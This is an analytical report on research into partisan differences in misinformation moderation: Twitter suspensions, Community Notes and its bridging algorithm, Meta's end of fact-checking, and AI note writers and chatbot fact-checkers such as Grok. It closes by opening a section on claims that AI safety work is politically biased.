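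Platforms did not need the NSF to automate moderation. Facebook was already using its own software to find suspected misinformation and limit its spread, and TrustLab was already selling a service that matched posts to published fact-checks. Automated moderation at scale was already happening and carried real risks of error, but the committee's examples were poor evidence of it. The committee's better argument was that taxpayers had financed the design of a tool that could have restricted lawful speech.

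At the February hearing, Republican representative Thomas Massie entered into the record a bill to ban federal spending on disinformation research grants, including grants for projects that had no means of restricting posts. In a December 2024 report, the committee extended the accusation of censorship to AI regulation. The NSF began terminating disinformation research grants in 2025.

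## 2024 and 2025: tests with judges from both parties

The WiseDex team had planned to let juries of Republicans and Democrats decide which claims were misleading. Two other studies used judges from both parties to test whether American conservatives would still appear to share more misinformation if liberals did not decide what was false. Mosleh and colleagues, in their 2024 *Nature* paper on asymmetric sanctions, asked a politically balanced panel to rate news sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X users' verdicts on Community Notes, the corrections that users write for one another's posts.

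### Who decides what is false

Fact-checkers, journalists and academics usually judge which claims are false. If they treat conservative claims more harshly than liberal ones, they will find more falsehoods on the right even when both sides post the same number.

The error would also affect studies of platforms. If a company suspended people who linked to sites on a slanted list, researchers who checked those users against a similar list would find that they shared more misinformation than other users did, and would conclude that the company treated them fairly. They would reach that conclusion however slanted the lists were. Comparing several lists would not expose the problem if people with similar politics had compiled them all.

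In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collected fourteen replies from researchers. Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University wrote that an apparent lack of bias in moderation "could simply reflect initial biases in content classification". They thought skeptical conservatives might find judgements from politically diverse crowds more convincing.

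*Study*, a hostile reply to Mosleh and colleagues in the conservative magazine The New American, raises the same objection, citing the Hunter Biden laptop story. That story counts against Twitter and Facebook, but the article treats Mosleh and colleagues' ratings as the work of professional fact-checkers and ignores the panels they recruited to meet this objection.

### Why counts of suspensions prove little

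Complaints about enforcement often start from lists of suspended accounts. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes an early example by the writer Richard Hanania, who listed 22 accounts that Twitter had suspended and noted that 21 belonged to Trump supporters. Techdirt objects that several of these accounts belonged to neo-Nazis, including the American Nazi Party.

A bigger and better sample would have the same weakness. For example, a platform with a rule against sharing false stories might have 1,000 conservative and 1,000 liberal accounts. It could enforce the rule neutrally and suspend half of the rule-breakers on each side, or enforce it with bias and suspend most of the conservative rule-breakers but few of the liberal ones.

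| | Accounts that broke the rule | Accounts suspended | Share of rule-breakers suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral enforcement: conservatives | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Neutral enforcement: liberals | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Biased enforcement: conservatives | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| Biased enforcement: liberals | 60 | 15 | 25% |

The public sees 50 suspended conservatives and 15 suspended liberals whether enforcement is neutral or biased. Telling the two apart requires data on how many accounts on each side broke the rule.

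A biased judge can distort those data too. Suppose a researcher studying the biased platform wrongly counts 40 innocent conservatives as rule-breakers and misses 30 guilty liberals. The researcher will record 100 conservative and 30 liberal rule-breakers, and the platform will seem to have suspended exactly half of each group. A convincing test therefore needs behaviour data from judges whom conservatives have no special reason to distrust.

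### The Twitter users of 2020

In *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the presidential election in October 2020. From these they drew 9,000 at random, half of whom had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded the news sites that each person had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a 4.4-fold difference.

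To judge the links, the researchers took 60 news sites, made up of the 20 most shared in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. So did a nationally representative panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats, according to Jacob Sullum in Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*

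The median user in the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group, based on the balanced panel's ratings. The gap was also fourfold with the fact-checkers' ratings. Trump supporters still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings.

Sullum reports that the balanced panel gave relatively high scores to the right-leaning *New York Post* and *Daily Mail*, as well as to *The New York Times* and ABC News. It gave its lowest scores to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. A platform that followed these ratings would have had no reason to restrict the laptop story, which appeared in the *New York Post*.

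Republicans can distrust sites that mostly Republicans share, because few Republicans share links from such sites and the rest may not think well of them. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* reports three experiments comparing trust in mainstream sources with trust in sources that contradict them. Democrats trusted the mainstream source more than Republicans did and the dissenting source less, but members of both parties preferred the mainstream source. In the first experiment, Republicans gave it an average score of 4.43, compared with 3.24 for the dissenting one.

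Mosleh and colleagues found a similar link between conservatism and sharing low-quality information in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which came from Facebook, Twitter and survey experiments. In one survey experiment, conducted in 16 countries, conservatives shared more clearly false claims about Covid-19 than liberals did.

The team also cited evidence that conservative politicians in Britain and Germany share lower-quality sources than liberal ones. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, a study of 3.4 million tweets by American, British and German politicians from 2016 to 2022, suggests that the United States is unusual. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in Congress grew quickly over those years, while the gaps in Britain and Germany were smaller and hardly changed.

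### A neutral policy in simulation

The researchers then simulated a platform that ignored users' politics. Each low-quality link a user shared carried a 1% chance of suspension. Someone who shared 10 such links would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and someone who shared 40 would have a chance of about 33%.

When the balanced panel decided which sites were low-quality, this policy suspended 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters. Techdirt quotes the paper's finding that the fact-checkers' ratings gave equivalent results. The simulation demonstrates the paper's central claim that a neutral rule can produce a large partisan gap.

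The actual gap, however, was 4.4-fold. Twitter may have had other reasons for suspending people, and Sullum notes that nobody outside the company knows exactly what they were. The difference between 2.41 and 4.4 does not measure Twitter's bias, because the 1% chance was only an example and another figure would produce another ratio.

Some of those reasons probably had little to do with news links. The researchers estimated that Trump supporters in the sample were more likely to be bots. David Broniatowski of George Washington University told Jackson that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the Capitol, which fell within the study's nine months. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* cites earlier research in which users suspended around the 2020 election used more curses and insults than others and also shared more right-leaning news.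 Any of these could have widened the gap without political bias, but bias could also have widened it.

Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, reproduces a chart from the paper with the caption that political orientation "is not a unique predictor" of suspension. That is, a user's politics did not help predict suspension once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. This is some evidence against bias, but politics, link quality and the likelihood of being a bot were correlated in this sample, so their effects are hard to separate.

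According to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*, the researchers told The Washington Post that their results did not prove that the companies were completely unbiased. David Rand, one of the researchers, said their basic point would have been the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. The study does not establish whether Twitter was fair.

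A direct test would compare what a company did with similar posts from each side, but outsiders seldom have a list of the posts the company considered. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* uses such a list, made up of 1,035 posts that the Election Integrity Partnership had reported to Facebook or Twitter. The posts covered 78 misleading claims, and many repeated the same claims, so researchers could compare how the companies treated similar posts.

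The European Union goes further. It requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and collects those reasons in a public database. Anna Lenhart, another of the researchers who replied to Jackson, pointed out that the database leaves out the posts and accounts. A researcher can count how often a platform demoted posts for a given reason, but not how often it demoted conservatives.

Mosleh and colleagues also defended unequal results. They borrowed two terms from American discrimination law, "disparate treatment" (treating groups differently) and "disparate impact" (a neutral rule affecting one group more). They wrote that political orientation is not a protected category in the United States, and that reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal that can justify a disparate impact. This is a value judgement, and someone who thinks platforms should not police falsehood at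 all could reject it while accepting every figure in the study.

### Weaknesses of the site ratings

Fact-checkers and journalists had sorted sites into three categories, and the researchers, not the panel, chose the 60 sites from these. The panel therefore could not give a low rating to an unreliable left-leaning site that was missing from the list. The researchers reduced the influence of professional judgement but did not remove it.

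Like all source-quality ratings, the panel's scores applied to outlets, not individual stories. Low ratings from Republicans can rebut the complaint that only liberals distrust a site, but they cannot establish that a particular story was false.

Familiarity may explain some of the ratings. Many people have never heard of Real News Right Now, and they may rate an unknown outlet low whether or not its reporting is good. If conservatives link to more obscure outlets than liberals do, this tendency among raters would make conservatives' links look worse. Including Republican raters helps somewhat, since they may know conservative outlets better, but most Republicans don't know the smallest sites either. The fact-checkers had more reason to know the sites, and their ratings led to the same result, but relying on them brings back the objection that the panels were meant to avoid.

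Sullum largely accepted the study and wrote that it complicated Republicans' story about biased moderators. He stressed its timing as well as the unknown reasons for suspension. He thought Trump supporters were naturally more likely to share claims that the 2020 election was stolen in the period after it, just as Democrats were surely more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The seven other datasets partly answer this objection, because they run from 2016 to 2023 and show a gap in the same direction. But none of them isolates the months after Clinton's defeat, when the pattern he described would have appeared.

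He also repeated the researchers' warning that people who post about politics are unlike the general public. The 9,000 users had all shared a campaign hashtag, so the fourfold gap describes active supporters of the two candidates, not ordinary voters. The study also does not establish whether conservatives shared more misinformation because they saw more of it.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

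Community Notes avoids several of these problems because its users judge individual posts, with or without links. X shows a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Renault and colleagues treated that agreement as a sign that the post was misleading.

The researchers took English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 that flagged a post as misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person followed, using two methods. When the methods disagreed or one gave no answer, they used a language model to infer the party from up to 500 of the person's recent posts. They kept only users for whom at least two of the three sources agreed, which left 218,382 notes on 162,228 posts by 39,140 people.

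Sixty percent of these proposed notes were on Republicans' posts. But a proposed note may show only that someone disliked the post. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in this period, and only 13 won enough agreement to count as helpful. Raters found 10.41% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. In total, Republicans' posts received 13,658 helpful notes, 2.3 times the 5,911 on Democrats' posts.

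Two differences of about equal size produce the 2.3-fold gap. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and raters found those notes helpful 1.5 times as often. The difference in helpfulness remained after the researchers accounted for the topic and for the poster's followers, number of posts and verified status. Republicans' posts received most of the helpful notes on every subject, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

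The 2.3 ratio depends on how the researchers identified Republicans. Of the two methods based on whom people follow, one alone gave a ratio of 1.7 and the other alone gave 2.1. In March 2025, before the paper came out, Rand had told Jackson that 67% more Republican posts were flagged, which is close to the 1.7 ratio. The direction is the same in every version, but "about twice as many" is a safer summary than 2.3.

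Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans receive more notes because they post more. They collected 474,394 random English posts containing the word "the", dating from 2014 to November 2024, and estimated the politics of the people who wrote them. The Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the company, but Democrats still posted more. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) puts the number of accounts behind the notes at 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic. Helpful notes therefore averaged about 0.75 per Republican account and 0.28 per Democratic one, so the gap per account is slightly wider than the gap in totals.

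The random sample covers posts on every subject and does not measure views. It rules out the possibility that Republicans received more notes simply because they posted more, but they may have posted more about politics or reached more people. Either would have given users more opportunities to write notes about their posts, even if the two sides were equally accurate.

Renault and colleagues concluded that Republicans would face more sanctions than Democrats even on a platform that replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes. They also thought their result undercut the reason Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had given for abandoning fact-checkers, which was that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. The result does show that a partisan gap can arise without such bias, but fact-checkers could still be biased and widen the gap.

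### Who chooses the posts

A note must win agreement from both sides, but its writer alone chooses which post to annotate. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each publish 1,000 misleading posts, and users write notes on 600 of the Republican posts and 400 of the Democratic ones. If raters approve a tenth of the notes on each party's posts, 60 Republican posts and 40 Democratic ones will carry a note. Even with fair ratings and accurate notes, Republicans would seem to mislead people 1.5 times as often as Democrats.

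Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors tend to judge opponents' posts more harshly and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful, particularly on political subjects. Renault and colleagues replied that this behaviour cannot explain their result. If Democrats were writing careless notes about Republicans, raters from both sides should have rejected notes about Republicans more often, but they accepted them more often.

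This is strong evidence against the charge that partisans are targeting Republicans indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that users overlook misleading posts by Democrats, because posts without notes are not in the data. The higher acceptance rate for notes about Republicans could also arise if Democratic raters were quicker than Republican raters to reject notes about their own side. Sultan and colleagues found no such difference between the parties when people judged headlines, but people who volunteer to rate notes may be different.

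Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied the writers' choices more directly. In July 2024 X began letting ordinary users request a note on a post. The researchers examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each, and used a language model to estimate how misleading each post was. The model's ratings matched those of trained student assistants on 80% of a test sample.

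Among posts that the model judged equally misleading, those by the most right-leaning authors had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than those by the most left-leaning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The note writers also cited more left-leaning than right-leaning sources. These findings are consistent with a small tilt against Republicans in the choice of posts, but one far too small to produce a twofold gap by itself. The comparison depends on the model's judgement of what is misleading and covers only posts that other users had already singled out. Mosleh worked on this study and the two main ones, so the three are not independent, though X publishes the notes data for anyone to check.

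*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that requests for notes fall disproportionately on Democrats' posts, while the notes themselves fall more often on Republicans' posts. The paper leaves open whether such differences come from biased selection or from what each side posts.

Helpful notes also undercount misleading posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get one that raters accept. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) argue that requiring agreement across political lines leaves the most divisive material without notes. Falsehoods that one side firmly believes are the most likely to go without a note, so the 2.3-fold gap could be too high or too low, depending on which party posts more of them.

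In his reply to Jackson, Przemyslaw Grabowicz of the University of Massachusetts Amherst raised a worry opposite to that of conservatives. He wrote that the notes might lean to the right because right-wing users engage more with political content on X, though he had not tested this.

Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often*, a blog post about the study by Renault and colleagues, argues that Republicans are not wrong twice as often but "caught twice as often". This fairly describes the selection problem, but the post's other criticisms are less accurate. Users could not request notes until July 2024, after the study's data end, so the study contains no evidence that Democrats request more of them. The post also objects that the researchers had never seen the algorithm they relied on, but X publishes its code, and when Chuai and colleagues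 ran it, their results matched X's for 99.7% of notes.

The post makes a better point when it argues that scepticism about vaccines, which it now associates with Republicans, was for years common among wealthy Democrats. Republicans received a larger share of the helpful notes on health than on any other subject, but the notes cover only eighteen months. If the system had existed fifteen years earlier, a similar study might have found a smaller gap on health, or a gap in the other direction.

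## 2025 and 2026: crowd notes and AI fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrections instead. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created", according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (2025). Joel Kaplan, who had objected to removing the Project P pages in 2016 and was by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, told Fox News that the fact-checkers' bias was in "what they choose to fact-check and how".

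Kaplan's complaint about which claims fact-checkers chose to check has some support, because they covered right-leaning stories far more often than left-leaning ones around the 2022 midterms. There is less support for his complaint about their verdicts, because panels with equal numbers from each party rated news sites much as fact-checkers did. PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, Sanders, wrote in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* (2025) that Zuckerberg offered "no examples or data". PolitiFact was about to lose its partnership with Meta, but the transcript supports the criticism.

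Along with changing its fact-checking, Meta dropped some of its rules on immigration and gender. It would use software to look for illegal and very harmful posts, wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations, and require more certainty before removing anything. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals. He also moved the moderation teams out of California and put American content review in Texas, where he thought people would worry less about bias. The move could make moderation seem more neutral without changing any decisions, since moderators in both states apply the same rules.

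Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO*.

### What replaced Meta's fact-checkers

Under the old programme, Meta reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers rated false, and its software copied the labels onto duplicates. Meta doesn't reduce the spread of posts with notes, and users have to write and rate a new note for every copy.

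In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) uses these differences to explain a large gap in output. Meta reported in September 2026 that more than 1.4 million contributors had produced over 50,000 notes in a year and a half. In the European Union, where professional fact-checking continues, Meta put fact-checking labels on about 49 million pieces of content in 2025 alone. The EU is a bigger market, and most of those labels were probably copied automatically. But copying matters, because one fact-check can cover a false story that a hundred pages repost, while Community Notes would need a hundred notes.

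Meta says that Community Notes now appear on twice as many American posts per day as fact-checks did. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined whether they appear on the same falsehoods. He looked up Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

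The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let fact-checkers flag under the old programme. Many others contained opinions or unnecessary context and corrected nothing.

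Mantzarlis had to gather the notes from a data feed behind Meta's public page, because the page links to only about 40 a day. The feed leaves out notes that raters rejected, so outsiders can't compare how raters treated notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts, as Renault and colleagues could on X. This makes it hard to tell whether the new system has fixed the bias that Zuckerberg cited as his reason for adopting it.

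The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concluded in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that notes could improve debate if they were numerous, fast and hard to manipulate, but could be dangerous in repressive countries and during some elections and crises. Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. The Board then urged the company to keep professional fact-checkers alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

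### How the algorithm scores a note

Meta took the idea of crowd notes from X, which publishes its algorithm. In the original pilot, X showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Because raters favoured their own side, a partisan majority could decide which notes everyone saw. X replaced this with a "bridging" algorithm, which scores notes on the approval that raters' shared politics can't explain.

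A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The general average reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and leniency is how much more or less generous a rater is than other people. The viewpoint scores come from patterns of agreement in past ratings. The software has no data on which party a rater supports, but in practice negative scores go with left-leaning raters and positive ones with right-leaning raters (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). If a rater and a note have viewpoint scores with the same sign, their product is positive, and the algorithm expects the rater to like the note for political reasons. The software chooses the values that best fit all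 the actual ratings. X shows a note if its helpfulness term passes a threshold, 0.40 in X's published method.

Suppose the general average is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of 0, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Two notes receive 100 ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
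| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the prediction has to come to 1 for left-leaning raters and 0 for right-leaning ones. A helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5 achieve this:

- Left-leaning raters: 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
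- Right-leaning raters: 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

Note A is more popular than Note B, but it fails because the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support. Another thousand left-leaning supporters would not help, because the two sums would stay the same.

The real calculation also pulls each note's helpfulness score towards zero unless enough ratings support a higher one, so a good note that few people have rated can fail. X has a separate filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side, even if most ratings are positive.

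The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. If Note A were accurate and the ten right-leaning raters had rejected it out of loyalty, it would still fail.

### What agreement costs

Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of a post fell by nearly half once a note appeared. But notes in that study took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Another study they cite put the average at about 24 hours, and found that other users had debunked 99.3% of misleading posts in replies within two hours.

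Notes on the most divisive subjects often never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes the group examined about the 2024 presidential election. The group campaigns for stricter moderation and chose which notes to call accurate, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, X's formula for deciding which notes to show would be expected to hold back many notes on such a divisive subject.

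In simulations that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, a small fraction of poor raters, including people who marked down notes from the other side, could keep helpful notes from ever appearing. Mündges calls this a veto for partisans. Defenders of the design can answer that a correction one side rejects outright would probably persuade few of the people who most need it, and would revive the complaint that drove Meta away from fact-checkers. Both points seem right, and a company's choice of design depends on whether it worries more about missing a falsehood or imposing a disputed verdict.

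### Software that writes the notes

On 2 September 2025, X began letting outside developers' software propose notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and they can see which ones came from AI.

Li and Bakker built one of these AI writers and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, it searched the web and X and decided whether there was enough evidence for a note. If there was, it wrote one and checked its quality. It published 1,614 notes, and the researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

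Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI's notes, but by very different margins. The study's statistical model gives these average ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The AI's advantage was about a tenth of the scale among left-leaning and neutral raters and almost nothing among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggest that the AI used more neutral language and better sources. Right-leaning raters may trust those sources less, though the ratings can't confirm this. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories and had little or no advantage on posts with AI-generated material.

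Although the AI's notes had better ratings, X displayed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The researchers attribute this to timing, because AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

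*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the free-market think tank R Street, reports results more favourable to AI notes. It covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

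Part of this gap arises because R Street compared notes on different posts, and AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged. Also, 17.6% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.8%. Li and Bakker compared notes on identical posts, which is a better test of quality, and found a smaller advantage. R Street's figures are better evidence of how much the software adds to the supply of notes.

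Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the AI writer they built as part of X's Community Notes team. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than just before software could take part in Community Notes.

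X says this leaves users in control because they request and rate the notes, but software makes many decisions before a rater sees anything. X's AI writer predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note and works on those first. It drafts several notes, discards those that seem likely to fail, and later withdraws any that are getting poor ratings. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its success rate. A writer with a 10% success rate, after subtracting its rejected notes, may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500.

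These rules save volunteers' time, but they also reward software for avoiding arguments the two sides will never settle. R Street's figures suggest that AI writers have not avoided politics in general, since their political notes succeeded nearly three times as often as those written by humans. The posts at risk of being skipped are the most divisive, which were already the least likely to get a note.

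### Asking a chatbot directly

X users can also skip the raters by tagging Grok, the chatbot built into X, and asking "is this true?" They usually get a public answer within seconds. Until at least September 2025, they could do the same with a bot from the AI search company Perplexity.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language requests sent to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. They counted 1.67 million in the paper's first version and about 1.56 million in a later one. People who asked Grok to check a post were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts than Democrats' posts. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning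 accounts.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. *@Grok Is This True?* also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. In the paper's first version, which used a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched the fact-checkers' verdicts 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The later version tested Grok 3 on 188 posts. It agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

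*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. It also describes mistakes about breaking news, including Grok's false claim that a transgender pilot had caused a helicopter crash. Older stories are easier because the bots can find existing reporting and fact-checks.

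This dependence on human work also limits what accuracy tests can prove. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, which scored each model by whether it predicted PolitiFact's rating. A perfect score would show that the model can reproduce PolitiFact's judgement, so someone who thinks PolitiFact is biased would conclude that the model had learned the bias.

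Grok may also be drawing people away from writing notes. The news site Indicator reports on a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have grown if X had never introduced Grok. Actual requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection within three months. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but did not claim to show its cause. AI writers have since more than made up for the drop in displayed notes.

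### Whether the partisan difference survives

Grok also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', consistent with the 2.3-fold difference in helpful notes. Conservatives would find it hard to dismiss Grok as liberal, because it belongs to Elon Musk and most people who consult it are Republicans.

However, this evidence is less independent of earlier findings than it looks, because chatbots learn from and search the same news reports and fact-checks that critics distrust. R Street found that AI note writers often cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. If those sources judge the right more harshly, the software could repeat their slant in millions of answers. The bots' inconsistency is a smaller worry, because random errors would tend to shrink a difference between the parties, not create one.

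The choice of posts is a separate problem. Bots check what users ask about, and users of both parties asked more about Republicans. On X's formal system for requesting notes, however, more of the requests were about Democrats' posts. Which party appears to need more checking can therefore depend on how users request the checks.

### What neutrality could mean here

Whichever fact-checking method a company chooses, available evidence suggests Republicans in the United States will receive more corrections than Democrats. The company then has to decide whether its system can still be neutral.

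Mosleh and colleagues, like Facebook's former Responsible AI team, would say that a chatbot can be fair even if it flags one party's posts more often, provided that it treats similar posts alike. By that standard, it is biased only if it makes more mistakes about one party's posts. This is hard to check because, as Facebook found, there is no agreed list of accurate posts. A single agreement rate for all posts does not help either, because it could hide errors that mostly hurt one side.

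Community Notes gets around the problem by publishing a note when people who usually disagree accept it, rather than by ruling on what is true. This makes it hard for either side to complain about the total number of notes its posts receive. But readers will see some false posts without a note because the posts' supporters refused to approve one, and leaving those posts alone also favours one side.

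Kaplan's team at Facebook wanted equal effects on both sides. Equal effects on X would mean hiding approved notes on Republicans' posts or showing unapproved ones on Democrats' posts, and few people would defend doing either to a particular post.

Another approach is to let people choose their own fact-checker, as Republicans who ask Grok and Democrats who ask Perplexity already do. Each side might then accept verdicts that it would reject from the other's bot. An experiment in the study of the two bots gives some support for this, since reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when people knew they came from Grok. But this doesn't resolve disagreements between the bots, and a company that wants to label a post for everyone must still pick one verdict.

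Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, ask whether a system can confirm a post as well as correct it, a question all of these answers miss. They studied a sample of users' questions to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Perplexity's model agreed with most of the verdicts in a sample the researchers tested. Excluding questions that were jokes or taunts barely changed the proportion. If Grok is right, people who doubted a post enough to ask about it were wrong to doubt it about half the time.

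Community Notes does not publicly defend the half of questioned posts that were wrongly doubted. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the study, but X's rules kept all of them off the posts. This matters for a party whose posts attract more questions, because the public record shows that party's errors but not its critics' mistakes. X has said that it plans to let such notes appear. That would not remove the difference in corrections, but Republicans would also see their posts defended, which has not often happened under either the fact-checkers or Community Notes.

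## 2023 to 2026: AI safety work is accused of political bias

"AI safety" usually means work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. Some people also use the term for limits on offensive or misleading answers, and much of the dispute over its politics comes from these two meanings. A chatbot's developer shapes every answer before the user sees it, while a platform can act on a post only after someone has written it, so people who objected to content moderation expected political control of AI to be more powerful and harder to notice.

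### Warnings from the social media disputes

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sits on Meta's board, compared AI alignment to social media moderation in an essay for his firm, a16z. He accepted that every platform has to restrict some content, because some is illegal everywhere. But he argued that once a system exists for restricting even the worst content, government agencies and campaigners demand that it cover more and more. He thought the pressure over hate speech and misinformation was moving to AI under the name of "alignment". He expected the fight over what AI may say to matter more than the one over social media, because AI would come to control so much else.

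Andreessen also accused some supporters of AI regulation of self-interest. He used a comparison from economics between Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they sincerely opposed alcohol, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban. In AI, he wrote, people with sincere concerns were giving cover to companies that wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture.

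Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen gave no example of AI censorship that had gone too far. The record on social media partly supports his slippery slope argument, since Biden officials pressed Facebook to go beyond its own rules on vaccines in 2021. It does not support his claim that the slope is inevitable, because Meta and X have both loosened their rules since.

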